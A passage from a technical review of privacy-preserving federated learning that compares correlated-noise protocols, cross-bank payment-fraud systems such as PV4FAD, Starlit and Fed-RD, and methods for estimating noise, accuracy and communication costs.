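Kalinin and Lampert make the matrix "banded" by setting its entries to zero beyond a chosen distance from the diagonal. Jin and colleagues set that distance to the number of batches in an epoch. A record returns only after a whole epoch, so its contributions affect separate rows of CX. Training for 20 epochs therefore raises the sensitivity by a factor of √20, as it does with independent noise.

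For 20 epochs at ε = 1, without momentum, the formulas give approximately these amounts of noise, in multiples of the clipping bound:

| Batches | Noise | Size of each draw | Total after 7,820 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the clients | Independent | 16.7 | 1,480 |
| Random and secret | Independent | 1 to 1.5 | 90 to 130 |
| Known to the clients | Correlated | 29 | 120 |

Correlated noise therefore makes up for nearly all the lost sampling benefit at this ε, and its proof doesn't depend on keeping the batches secret. It is also easy to add to the protocol because the matrix C is public, so each server can multiply its shares of the noise by C⁻¹ without communicating.

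The method needs tuning. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, also changes A and C. With networks trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, the top model reached 69.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without momentum and 51.74% with it. At ε = 10, accuracy was almost the same with and without momentum. Jin and colleagues warn that choosing between settings also weakens the privacy guarantee, since the comparison uses private data.

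Better matrices have appeared since. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) reports a lower expected error than the square-root method. *Back to Square Roots* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy after ten epochs at ε = 9, with random sampling in every case, of 44.6% with independent noise, 49.8% with the banded square root and 61.8% with a newer factorisation. A builder could replace the public matrix without changing the rest of the protocol, as long as the noise is scaled to the new matrix's sensitivity.

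### Training the local networks too

A network trained on public data may suit the private records badly. To improve it, a client has to know how each record's error would change if its embedding changed. The servers can't return these values exactly, because they would reveal the labels, and noise large enough to protect every single value would make them useless. Jin and colleagues return one noisy sum per batch and let the client work backwards:

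1. The client chooses a layer of its network. For each record in the batch, it computes how the embedding depends on that layer's parameters, and secret-shares these derivatives along with the embedding.
2. The servers use them to compute the layer's gradient for each record. They join it to the top model's gradient and clip the combined vector.
3. They add up the clipped vectors, add correlated noise and return to each client the part that concerns its layer.
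4. The client estimates the gradients of the individual records from this sum.

For step 4, let s be the noisy sum and let J contain the derivatives that the client computed in step 1. Then s = Jv + noise, where v lists the unknown gradients. The client can estimate v by ridge regression:

v̂ = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀs

where λ holds down large values that are probably due to noise.

For example, suppose the batch has two records with one-number embeddings, and the layer has two parameters. The first record's derivatives are 1 and 2, the second's are 3 and 1, and the unknown gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. The exact sums are 0.5·1 − 0.2·3 = −0.1 and 0.5·2 − 0.2·1 = 0.8. A client that received these sums could solve two equations and recover the gradients exactly, so the servers have to add noise. If noise changes the first sum to 0, solving the equations gives 0.48 and −0.16 instead.

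The real problem is much harder, with 128,000 unknowns for 128 records whose embeddings have 1,000 numbers each. The clients train LoRA adapters, small add-on layers that have few parameters because their rank is limited, here to 8. An ordinary linear adapter of rank 8 provides at most about 9,000 independent equations, so the estimates would be rough even without noise.

That may help explain why the gain was small. With ImageNet networks and no momentum, training the adapters raised accuracy from 69.25% to 69.63% at ε = 1 and from 71.22% to 71.53% at ε = 8. Jin and colleagues blame the strong noise and hope better noise mechanisms will make the method more useful.

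The privacy proof also has a gap. Each client updates its adapters using the estimated gradients and its own unencrypted records. One customer's data therefore changes the local network without any noise, which changes other customers' later embeddings. The proof doesn't cover this route because it treats the noisy gradients as the only link between one step and the next. A client could close the gap by updating each layer only with the noisy gradient the servers returned for it, because that update would be post-processing.

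### What limits the accuracy

Jin and colleagues tested their protocols on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on either ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a public set of small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs, accuracy was as follows:

| Public training data | Protocol | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Secret shuffle | 90.01% | 69.38% | 73.69% |
| ImageNet | Correlated noise, better setting | 90.01% | 69.25% | 71.22% |
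| CIFAR-100 | Secret shuffle | 91.42% | 81.19% | 81.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Correlated noise, better setting | 91.42% | 77.22% | 81.12% |

With CIFAR-100 networks and a secret shuffle, raising ε from 1 to 8 reduces the noise but improves accuracy by only half a point, leaving the model almost ten points below the one without privacy. This suggests that noise does not cause most of the gap.

Two other differences could explain it. The model without privacy trains its local networks, while the private ones leave them fixed, and only the private models clip their gradients. Jin and colleagues didn't run a model with fixed networks and no noise, so the table can't separate these effects. Short training seems to matter less, since training for 100 epochs instead of 20 raised the CIFAR-100 result at ε = 8 only from 81.67% to 82.98%.

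An extra experiment suggests that the fixed networks limit accuracy. The adapters were again trained with clipped gradients, but the batches were chosen by random sampling and the clients were told which records were in them. This allowed much less noise for the same stated ε. With ImageNet networks, accuracy reached 84.46% at ε = 4 after 100 epochs, compared with 71.93% at ε = 5 for the secret-shuffle model with fixed networks. Both clip their gradients, but with different bounds (2 and 1.2). The ε of 4 doesn't hold against the clients, because they know the batches, so the experiment is evidence only about accuracy.

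Ruan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with a similar one-layer classifier on a different public network, which also suggests that the features matter more than the noise. However, each of their parties had whole images, and a network trained on whole images may perform poorly on parts of them. Before using more of the privacy budget, a builder should compare several public networks. Training the top model with fixed networks and no clipping or noise, then adding clipping alone, would show how much accuracy is lost to the features, the clipping and the noise. These tests should use public data that resembles the private records.

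Jin and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on models trained for 100 epochs. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.68 on the model without privacy and at most 0.52 on the private models at ε = 8.

This is encouraging, but some of the protection probably comes from the fixed networks. With ImageNet networks, the top model has only about 20,000 parameters, so it can memorise much less than two complete image networks can. An average over all records could also hide a few that are easy to identify.

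### Running time and traffic

The three servers exchange data throughout every step. Multiplying the published cost of one batch by 391 gives the cost of an epoch with ImageNet networks on a fast local network:

| Protocol | Time per batch | Traffic per batch | Time per epoch | Traffic per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret shuffle | 14.88 s | 474 MB | 1.6 hours | 185 GB |
| Correlated noise | 14.57 s | 454 MB | 1.6 hours | 177 GB |
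| Correlated noise, with adapters | 132.8 s | 6,221 MB | 14.4 hours | 2.4 TB |

Twenty epochs with a secret shuffle would take about 32 hours and transfer about 3.7 terabytes. On a simulated long-distance connection, a batch takes 84 seconds, so the same training would take more than a week. Shuffling adds about 2% to the time, so the proof of its ε is a better reason than speed to prefer correlated noise in this case. Training the adapters takes nine times as long and sends 14 times as much data, but improves the result by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

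All three servers ran on a single thread of one laptop, so training should be faster on proper hardware. But the figures exclude the preparation before training, which includes sampling the noise. With 20,000 parameters and 7,820 steps, the servers need about 156 million noise values. At the speed of Fu and Wang's two-party sampler on a local network, sampling would take 34 seconds per batch, longer than the training itself. The sampler that Jin and colleagues use may be faster.

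Honest-but-curious servers can avoid joint sampling if each one draws noise with half the required variance and secret-shares it. This allows for one corrupt server and makes the total noise only 22% larger than necessary.

The servers could instead add noise once, to the final weights. With fixed local networks, a one-layer top model is logistic regression, so adding a penalty on large parameters would let the servers treat it like other convex models. They would need 20,000 noise values rather than 156 million, and it wouldn't matter who knew the batches. Jin and colleagues didn't test this approach.

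### Methods that add noise to the embeddings

Clients that don't want to rely on three servers can protect their embeddings themselves, by clipping each one and adding noise before sending it. Jin and colleagues compared this with their protocols, using ImageNet networks and 100 epochs:

| ε | Secret shuffle | Correlated noise, no momentum | Noise added by clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.71% | 65.14% | 10.29% |
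| 5 | 71.93% | 73.63% | 16.69% |
| 10 | 73.88% | 74.41% | 28.16% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an accuracy of 10.29% is about as good as guessing. A client with a fixed network could add noise once and reuse the noisy embeddings in every epoch. Even then, at ε = 1, the noise on a 1,000-number embedding would be more than 100 times as long as the clipped embedding.

Noise also does more damage inside the model than on a gradient. Noise on a gradient is just added to it, while noise on the parties' scores passes through the loss function first (Beznosikov, Kormakov and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning*). For example, a score of 2 in logistic regression means a probability of 0.88. Noise that adds or subtracts 3 with equal chance averages to zero, but it changes the probability to 0.99 or 0.27, which average only 0.63. Beznosikov and colleagues rewrite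 the training problem so that the noise stays additive, by treating the combined scores as separate variables that have to agree with the parties' contributions. This makes the noise less disruptive, but the parties still have to add as much of it.

Some methods with client-side noise seem to do far better. In a 20-epoch comparison at ε = 1, FedBCD, in which parties take several local training steps between exchanges, reached 68.22% accuracy, compared with 66.71% for the secret shuffle and 67.14% for correlated noise. FedBCD used embeddings of 60 numbers, which need less noise in total. ADMM, a related method, reached 65.79%, but Jin and colleagues point out that its privacy analysis relies on random batches that all the clients know. Its stated ε therefore doesn't hold between the clients. At ε = 8, both of Jin and colleagues' protocols with fixed networks were slightly more accurate than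 FedBCD and ADMM.

Tran and colleagues apply their coin-tossing mechanism to the embeddings. Suppose a number in an embedding lies between −1 and 1, and one party's value is 0.5. That party might toss 16 coins that each land heads with probability 0.625, and submit the number of heads. Secure aggregation shows the server only the parties' total, so each party needs less randomness than if it sent its embedding separately. But the server still gets a noisy sum for every record, instead of one for the whole batch.

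In *OPUS-VFL* (Madabushi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), each client adds Gaussian noise to its own embeddings and sends them unencrypted. The client can choose its own ε within set limits, and the server rewards it for its contribution to accuracy, its level of privacy and the resources it uses.

The methods require different kinds of trust:

| Method | What a server sees | Who sees the labels | Main trust assumption |
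|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Random shares, then the final noisy model | Only the client that holds them | No two servers collude |
| Tran and colleagues | A noisy sum of embeddings for each record | The server | The server and the parties don't collude |
| Madabushi and colleagues | Each client's noisy embedding for each record | The server | The server follows the protocol |

The last design suits a bank that runs the server and holds the labels, and whose partners can accept heavy noise on their own columns. If the label holder wants to hide its labels from whoever runs the training, only the three-server design fits. Those servers should belong to organisations with separate staff and systems, because anyone who gains access to two servers can read every embedding and label.

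## Data divided both ways: detecting payment fraud across banks

The US and UK governments built a prize competition around data split by both columns and records, and White House (2023) lists the final winners. In the competition's scenario, a payment network wants to detect anomalous payments, which may be fraud or money laundering. It knows each payment's amount, currency, time and two accounts, and it has labels for past payments. The banks know things about the accounts that the network doesn't, such as whether they have suspended one or marked it as suspicious. The organizers of the British half asked for complete systems with both input and output privacy, according to its official page, DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*.

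All the data was synthetic. Swift, which runs an international messaging service for banks, created the payments, and BNY Mellon and Deutsche Bank developed the account data, according to the National Science Foundation's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. One version of the data had about five million training payments and 16 banks, and roughly one payment in 950 was anomalous.

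Federated averaging doesn't work here, because the banks have no labels to train on. Protocols for data split by columns don't work either, because they assume that the same row describes the same person in every table. Each payment involves two accounts, usually at different banks, and one account can appear in hundreds of payments. The parties need something closer to a database join, which copies an account's details to every payment that uses it. Because of this copying, it also matters whether the privacy unit is a payment or an account.

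### One flag joined to one payment

Suppose the network checks an ordinary-looking payment of €900. The trained model classifies such payments as anomalous if the sender's bank has flagged the account, and as normal otherwise. The parties evaluate the model under perfect encryption, so the network sees only the answer. If the answer is "anomalous", the network can still infer that the account is flagged, which is what the bank wanted to hide.

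Noise added during training doesn't prevent this. It hides how much this account's flag influenced the model, but the bank has to look the flag up again to make the prediction. Hiding the flag then requires adding noise to the flag itself or to the prediction.

The simplest way to add it is randomised response. The bank reports the true flag with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), and the opposite otherwise. Suppose that 5,000 of 500,000 accounts are flagged, so the network starts with a 1% suspicion about any account:

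| ε | Chance of a true report | Network's suspicion after the report "flagged" | Unflagged accounts reported as flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 3,300 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 133,000 |

At ε = 1 the flag is well protected but nearly useless, because there are about 133,000 false reports and only about 3,700 true ones. The bank could instead report, for example, 10% of the unflagged accounts and 27% of the flagged ones, which cuts the false reports to 49,500 but leaves only about 1,400 true ones. The share of correct reports is still 2.7%, and no choice of reporting probabilities can raise it at this ε.

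The bank should also randomise each account's flag once and reuse the result, because otherwise the network could infer the true flag from the majority of repeated reports.

Most models use many columns, so one output usually reveals less than it does here. But anyone who knows the model can work out what it would output with the flag and without it. If those two outputs differ, the actual output reveals whether the flag is present.

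### How PV4FAD trains a forest

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning over Vertically and Horizontally Partitioned Data* (Kadhe, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes PV4FAD, an IBM system that won second prize in the first phase of the US challenge. It trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on each payment. PV4FAD picks the splits in each tree at random and uses the data only to label the leaves, whereas Pivot chooses each split based on the data, so its finished tree can leak information.

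The payment network creates a key pair for homomorphic encryption and keeps the secret key. The banks and a separate server, the aggregator, have only the public key. Training runs as follows:

1. The network builds the trees from random tests, such as "the currency is US dollars" or "the sender's account has flag 00". In the basic version, each path through a tree contains at most one test on a bank's flag. The banks never see the trees.
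2. Some leaves depend only on the network's own columns. The network counts the normal and anomalous payments that reach each of these and gives it the label of the larger group.
3. Other leaves also depend on a flag. Suppose a leaf requires dollars, an amount below 500,000 and flag 00. The network finds the payments that pass the first two tests and lists the sending accounts, with the number of payments from each. It makes separate lists for normal and anomalous payments, pads them to a fixed size, encrypts them and sends them to the banks.
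4. Each bank compares the encrypted list with its own accounts that have flag 00, and adds up the payments of those that match. If the list has account 17 with three payments, 23 with one and 31 with two, and the bank has flag 00 on 17 and 31, it gets an encrypted 5.
5. Each bank adds Laplace noise to its encrypted counts. The aggregator adds up the counts from all the banks and sends the encrypted totals back.
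6. Each bank compares the normal and anomalous totals under encryption. This gives an encrypted label of 0 or 1, which the bank stores but can't read.

In step 4, the bank has to check whether two account numbers are equal without seeing one of them. It does this bit by bit, with the product

∏ (1 − aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the bits of the two numbers. Each factor is 1 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ, so the product is 1 only for identical numbers. The bank multiplies it by the encrypted payment count and adds up the results.

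To check a new payment, the network follows it through each tree. If the payment reaches a test on a flag, the network sends the encrypted account number and the possible leaves to the account's bank. The bank selects the right leaf under encryption and returns its encrypted label. The network decrypts the labels and takes a majority vote.

| Party | What it holds | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
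| Payment network | The secret key, the trees and the labels of its own leaves | Each tree's label for each payment it checks |
| Bank | The encrypted labels of the other leaves | Which flag values the trees test, and that a payment involves one of its accounts |
| Aggregator | Each bank's encrypted, noisy counts | How many leaves depend on a flag |

Banks that collude with the aggregator still learn nothing about the payments. If the network colludes with the banks or the aggregator, it can decrypt whatever they hold.

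### PV4FAD's noise

The noise in PV4FAD protects the leaf labels, which are the model's parameters. The privacy unit is one account. An account could appear in every payment, so hiding its effect on the counts would take enormous noise. The network therefore keeps at most a fixed number of payments per account and discards the rest at random. With a cap of 10 and ε = 1, each bank adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to each count.

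Kadhe and colleagues also train each tree on separate payments, so they don't have to divide the privacy budget among the trees. With 12 trees, dividing it would require 12 times as much noise. But separate payments can come from the same account, so this works only if the cap on payments per account applies to the whole forest. If it applied to each tree, an account with ten payments in every tree could influence all 12, and its total ε would be 12 instead of 1.

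Their definition of neighbouring datasets also doesn't quite match the secret, which is an account's flag. The definition adds or removes an account, but the network already knows from its own payments that the account exists. Changing a flag can move ten payments from one leaf to another, which changes two counts by ten each, so the ε for the flag is twice the stated value.

Each bank adds the full amount of noise rather than a share of it, although the paper calls the noise distributed. With 16 banks, the total noise has four times the standard deviation of one bank's noise. This reduces accuracy, but it also protects each bank's individual counts, a benefit the paper doesn't discuss. The network holds the only decryption key, so it could read a single bank's counts if the aggregator passed them on. With the full noise added, even those counts are differentially private. If each bank added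 only a share, the banks would be safer with threshold decryption.

### Accuracy and leakage in PV4FAD

Kadhe and colleagues report no detection accuracy. They timed the cryptography with one bank and left out the machine learning and the noise. With 100,000 accounts on each side and 800 leaves that depend on flags, training took 18 minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a million payments took 53 minutes.

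By a rough calculation, accuracy could be a problem. Five million payments include about 5,200 anomalous ones, an average of seven per leaf when spread over 12 trees with 64 leaves each. In the example with a cap of 10, the noise from 16 banks has a standard deviation of 57 on each count. Some leaves will receive far more anomalous payments than others, and only those could stand out from the noise.

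Normal payments outnumber anomalous ones almost everywhere, so a majority rule would label nearly every leaf as normal. Kadhe and colleagues therefore let the network rebalance the data first. It can discard normal payments, which keeps the counts small, or copy anomalous ones. The copies must count towards the cap; otherwise one account's influence grows, so the noise must grow too.

The predictions have the same weakness as the €900 example. The bank uses the account's exact flag to select a leaf, and the noise on the training counts doesn't protect that flag. If the leaf for flag 00 has the label 0 and its neighbour has the label 1, the decrypted label shows which flag the account has. Under the privacy proof, the network may know the leaf labels. Even without them, the network could notice that a few accounts get different answers from all the others. The banks could limit this leak by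 adding up the trees' labels under encryption, so that the network sees only the number of votes. A privacy guarantee would still need noise on the flag or the votes.

The prototype uses CKKS, which creates a smaller leak because its error depends on the data. Kadhe and colleagues know of no robust attack that extracts data from such complex computations, and they point to a way to mask the error with fresh noise. The bank would have to add this noise, because the payment network sees the decrypted number before anyone rounds it.

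### Starlit

Abadi, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Starlit*, put the noise on the flags themselves. Their system, which shared a first prize in the challenges, adds a third party called the flag collector:

1. The network and each bank run a private set intersection on account numbers joined to names and addresses. The bank learns which of its accounts have exactly the same details in the network's records. A mismatch may be a sign of fraud.
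2. For each payment, the network sends a random identifier to the two banks, along with the account number each one needs.
3. Each bank randomises the account's flag and sends it to the collector with the identifier and the result of the match.
4. The network and the collector now hold different columns about the same payments, so they can use an ordinary protocol for vertical data. Starlit uses SecureBoost, which trains boosted decision trees on encrypted gradients.

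The collector reduces a problem with many banks to one with two parties, and the other banks can continue if one drops out. The collector doesn't know whose flag it has, but it can count the payments between any two banks. The matching has its usual leak, which is worse if the network runs the matching only for accounts it suspects, because each bank then learns which accounts those are.

The privacy unit is one flag, and the chosen ε is 10. If 1% of accounts are flagged, someone who can link a noisy flag to its account can be 99.6% sure that a reading of "flagged" is correct. The network knows which account belongs to each identifier, so if it colluded with the collector, the two could learn nearly every flag. Even without collusion, when a payment reaches a test on a flag, the network has to ask the collector which branch the payment takes, and the answer in effect reveals the noisy flag.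 Most of Starlit's protection therefore comes from keeping the collector independent and limiting its answers, and very little comes from the noise.

Abadi and colleagues suggest replacing the noise with a voting protocol that reveals only whether enough banks flagged a person. They expect better accuracy because the flags would no longer need differential privacy. But an exact vote can also reveal its inputs. For example, with two banks and a threshold of one, a "no" means neither bank flagged the person.

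The challenge entries measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalous payments the system catches. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect system scores 1, and random alerts would score about 0.001 on this data.

Starlit's federated runs scored between 0.47 and 0.65. The paper presents the highest score as an improvement on the lowest, its baseline, but the baseline is the same system with shallower trees, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of privacy. A separate test compared noisy flags with exact ones in centralised training. Performance fell most when unflagged accounts were changed to flagged ones, as one would expect when nearly all flags are zero. Neither test included a model without bank data, so it isn't clear how much the flags helped.

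### Fed-RD

Khan, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-RD*, do make that comparison. Their system handles the split by columns and the split by records with a different protocol for each:

1. For each payment in a batch, the network computes an embedding from its own columns. The sender's bank and the receiver's bank compute embeddings of the two accounts, using copies of one shared account model.
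2. The party with the labels receives the embeddings. In one version, each party adds Gaussian noise to its embedding and sends it. In the other, the parties randomise their embeddings with coin tosses, as in Tran and colleagues' system, and a secure computation reveals only the sum.
3. The label holder makes a prediction, updates its top model and returns the derivatives that the others need for training.
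4. Each bank computes an update to the account model, clips it and randomises it with coin tosses. The banks add up their updates by secure aggregation, and everyone applies the noisy average.

On the challenge data, the best AUPRC was:

| Training data and noise | Separate noisy embeddings | Noisy sum |
|---|---|---|
| Payments only, no noise | 60% | 60% |
| With bank data, no noise | 79% | 80% |
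| With bank data, least noise | 77% | 78% |
| With bank data, medium noise | 73% | 75% |
| With bank data, most noise | 70% | 73% |

Adding bank data apparently improved the results by about 20 points, and at least half of that gain remained with the noise. However, the payments-only model used boosted trees while the others were neural networks, so part of the difference may come from the type of model. A neural network trained on payments alone would have been a better comparison.

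The summed version did better because it needs less noise. On a second synthetic dataset, about money laundering, it reached an AUPRC of 90% at the highest noise level, while the version with separate embeddings never reached 90%.

The privacy guarantee is much weaker than it appears from these results. Khan, Gupta and colleagues specify the noise through β, a parameter of the coin tosses, and give formulas for how privacy loss grows, but they don't report a final ε. For the version with separate embeddings, ε can be calculated. An embedding has 64 numbers between −1 and 1, so it can change by a Euclidean distance of up to 16. At the highest noise level, each number gets noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. By the exact Gaussian formula with δ = 10⁻⁵, one pass through the data gives an ε of about 47. Training took 120 passes to reach an AUPRC of 70%, which brings ε to about 2,750.

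The summed version needed only 50 passes to reach the same score. If its privacy loss per pass is the same, as the paper intends, its ε is still above 1,000. These figures are for one payment, and an account that appears in many payments has an even weaker guarantee. Real attacks might recover far less than such values allow, but the experiment doesn't show that useful accuracy is possible with an ε small enough to guarantee meaningful privacy.

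The system also leaves the labels unprotected, and Khan, Gupta and colleagues name protecting them as future work. The banks receive a derivative for each of their accounts in each payment, and can probably use it to tell which payments the network has labelled anomalous. The proofs also assume that no parties collude.

### Other designs for the same task

ScarletPets, the Rutgers University system that won first prize in the US, gives the banks a smaller role. *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* (2024) describes two steps. The first derives useful features from account data and labels, encodes them to protect privacy, and adds them to the network's payment table. In the second, the network alone trains a classifier on the enlarged table. It can keep improving the classifier without further input from the banks, and the paper reports no noteworthy loss of accuracy compared with centralised training.

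This arrangement suits the banks because they can finish their part and go offline. If the encoded features satisfy differential privacy, all later training is post-processing. The encoding must then provide the whole guarantee, because the network keeps the features and can study them indefinitely. The guarantee must also cover the encoded features needed for new payments.

*A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023) gives the banks a shared account model, as Fed-RD does. According to Khan, Gupta and colleagues, it adds Gaussian noise to the account embeddings without a formal privacy guarantee, and the banks send their models unprotected for averaging.

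Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2026) use the same structure in *HybridFL*, a more recent design that averages what the banks learn and fuses it with the network's features. For protection, they emphasise keeping the raw data where it is, so a builder who adopts this structure still has to add encryption and noise.

The three designs with the most detailed analyses compare as follows:

| | PV4FAD | Starlit | Fed-RD |
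|---|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Leaf counts | Each flag | Embeddings and the banks' updates |
| Privacy unit | One account | One flag | One payment, with a weaker guarantee for accounts |
| ε | Chosen by the builder | 10 | Above 1,000 by the calculation above |
| Accuracy without bank data (AUPRC) | Not reported | Not reported | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with bank data and noise (AUPRC) | Not reported | 0.47–0.65 | 0.70–0.78 |
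| Main trust assumption | The network doesn't collude with a bank or the aggregator | The network and the collector don't collude | No parties collude |

The accuracy figures for Starlit and Fed-RD aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different models and different columns. Both figures depend on how the synthetic data links flags to anomalies. If real banks' flags are later, rarer or less consistent across banks, the gain from joining them to payments could be much smaller than 20 points. Before building any of these systems, a payment network could measure the gain in a small trial by asking one or two banks to join historical flags to old payments in a secure environment, then training the same model with and without the flags.

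## Working out the cost in accuracy, time and communication

Fed-RD's ε of more than 1,000 was predictable before training began. A builder can make the same kind of estimate for any design, then use a few test runs to find out which parts of the design reduce accuracy and which take the most time.

### From a privacy budget to a noise level

Suppose every client takes part in all T rounds, and the noise on each sum has a standard deviation of σ times the clipping bound. Each round contributes 1/(2σ²) to the privacy loss ρ, so

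ρ = T/(2σ²)  and  ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

With T = 100, σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ is 0.125 and ε is about 2.5. Neighbouring datasets here differ by adding or removing one client. If they instead differ by replacing one client's data, the sum can change by twice as much, so ρ is four times as large and ε is 5.3.

The formula for ε is a convenient upper limit. The exact Gaussian formula gives about 2.0 for adding or removing a client and 4.4 for replacement, so it is the better choice for the final figure. To go from a target ε to a noise level, use

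√ρ = √(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ))  and  σ = √(T/(2ρ)).

An ε of 1 over 100 rounds requires σ = 49 by this route, or 37 by the exact formula.

If a client joins only k rounds and others may know which ones, k replaces T for that client. Secret random sampling lowers the noise further, but then the calculation needs software. Jin and colleagues used the Opacus library for their shuffled batches and Google's accounting library for correlated noise. As the problem with shuffling showed, the result is valid only if the protocol samples records the way the software assumes.

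Trial runs on the private data also use up the privacy budget. If a team tries ten settings at this noise level and looks at all ten models, the total ρ is 1.25 and the total ε is 8.8.

### Noise, model size and the number of clients

The noise on the mean update has a length of about

σC√d / n

where C is the clipping bound, d the number of parameters and n the number of clients. With a million parameters and C = 1, this gives:

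| Clients | Noise length, σ = 1 | Noise length, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The mean update has a length of at most 1. With 100 clients and σ = 1, even the noise for a single round is ten times that maximum.

A single round makes things look worse than they are, because useful updates tend to point the same way while noise partly cancels out. If all the updates point in the same direction, they add up to a length of at most TC, whereas the noise grows only with √T. Relative to the longest possible total update, the noise over the whole training is therefore

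σ√d / (n√T) = √(d/(2ρ)) / n.

The ratio of noise to signal doesn't depend on the number of rounds, because more rounds require more noise in each but also average more of it away. At ρ = 0.125 and a million parameters, the ratio is 20 for 100 clients and 0.02 for 100,000. In practice it will be higher, since clients' updates don't all point in the same direction.

By these formulas, the noise in the handwriting experiment by Grivet Sébert and colleagues was 4.2 times the maximum length of an update in each round. But the ratio for the whole training was 0.42, and the noise lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. A million-parameter model at ρ = 0.125 would need about 4,800 clients to reach the same whole-training ratio. One experiment isn't enough to set a general threshold, but a design with a ratio of 20 has little chance of producing an accurate model.

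### What a few hospitals can afford

Suppose five hospitals have 20,000 records each and want to train a million-parameter model for 100 rounds at ρ = 0.125. The value of n is 5 for client-level protection and the number of records for record-level protection. In the record-level case, each hospital clips every record's gradient, adds up the clipped gradients and contributes one sum per round.

| Protection | Noise relative to the longest possible total update |
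|---|---|
| Client-level, five hospitals together | 400 |
| Record-level, one hospital training alone | 0.1 |
| Record-level, each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own sum | 0.045 |
| Record-level, secure summation with one dose of noise | 0.02 |

Client-level protection is impractical here for almost any model. Even with 20 parameters, the ratio would be 1.8. Record-level protection is practical, and secure summation lets the hospitals treat their 100,000 records as one dataset, with only the noise that one dataset needs. If we allow for a hospital subtracting its own portion of the noise, the last figure rises only to 0.022.

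The record-level protection the hospitals chose doesn't hide facts that hold for most of one hospital's patients, such as a local outbreak or an unusual treatment policy. If those are trade secrets, the hospitals need a contract or a different project, because no realistic amount of noise will hide them.

### A ladder of test runs

A private model that performs badly may have too much noise, too tight a clipping bound, too few bits or a bug in the encryption. Five runs separate these causes, each keeping the changes made in the one before:

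| Run | What changes | If accuracy drops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain training | Nothing; this is the baseline | Choose a better model or better features |
| 2. Clipping | Limits on each record or client, and the weights that the privacy proof needs | Raise the bound, or rescale the inputs |
| 3. Protocol arithmetic | Whole numbers, the modulus, and polynomials in place of functions such as ReLU | Use more bits or better approximations |
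| 4. Trusted curator | One program sees all the data and adds the protocol's noise | Use less noise, fewer parameters or more data |
| 5. Full protocol | Real keys, shares, messages and dropouts | Look for a fault in the cryptographic layer |

The model and the number of rounds should stay the same across all runs. The clipping bound should be checked again in run 4, because doubling it reduces the distortion from clipping but also doubles the noise. The best bound is often lower with noise than without it.

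Run 3 matters most when the algorithm makes discrete choices. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) compares how its system groups clients with and without CKKS. A tiny numerical error can put a client near the border into the wrong group, though the same error would hardly matter in an average. The paper suggests addressing this with more precise CKKS settings or a better rule for regrouping.

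Runs 4 and 5 should give nearly the same results, provided the curator adds the same amount of noise as the protocol produces, including any extra for collusion and dropouts. Comparing accuracy alone can miss small differences. If accuracy varies by half a point from run to run, five runs of each version are too few to detect a half-point gap reliably, but 20 of each are probably enough.

A more informative test gives both versions the same starting parameters, batches and noise, and compares their parameters after one round. The parameters should match exactly with masks or BFV, and differ only by the expected error with CKKS. If the full protocol is clearly more accurate than the curator version, that also needs investigating, because the protocol may not be adding noise.

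Many published accuracy figures come from run 4. Yıldırım and colleagues trained on readable parameters, and Jin and colleagues probably did too, since they list a separate machine for "plaintext experiments" and give secure-computation times only for single batches. Such figures are good evidence of how noise and clipping affect accuracy, but they can't reveal a fault in the protocol.

Runs 1 to 3 do not use differential privacy, so a team should do them on public or synthetic data, or keep the results as confidential as the records.

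### Time and traffic

Measuring the time that protection adds requires a baseline of federated training without it. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), which covers models of cardiovascular risk, local training of a neural network took 9.9 hours in the federated system, while the whole job took seven seconds on centralised data. Encrypting the updates can't explain that gap. The versions with noise or encryption took about seven hours longer than plain federated averaging, but encryption took only 16.5 minutes longer than noise. Since drawing noise takes little computing, most of the seven hours probably came from something else, such as the software or differences between runs. Faster clients also sat idle while they waited for the slowest one.

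Of these protections, masking adds the least work for clients. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a masking scheme that adds less than 0.1 seconds to each client's round and, with 1,000 clients, would be 34 times as fast as Paillier. However, the paper extrapolates this comparison from ten clients by multiplying Paillier's time by the number of clients. Clients can encrypt at the same time, so the difference in waiting time may be smaller. In another of the paper's tests, standard secure aggregation fails when 20% of clients drop out, because their masks stay in the sum. The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues removes those masks, so the test seems to use a weaker version.

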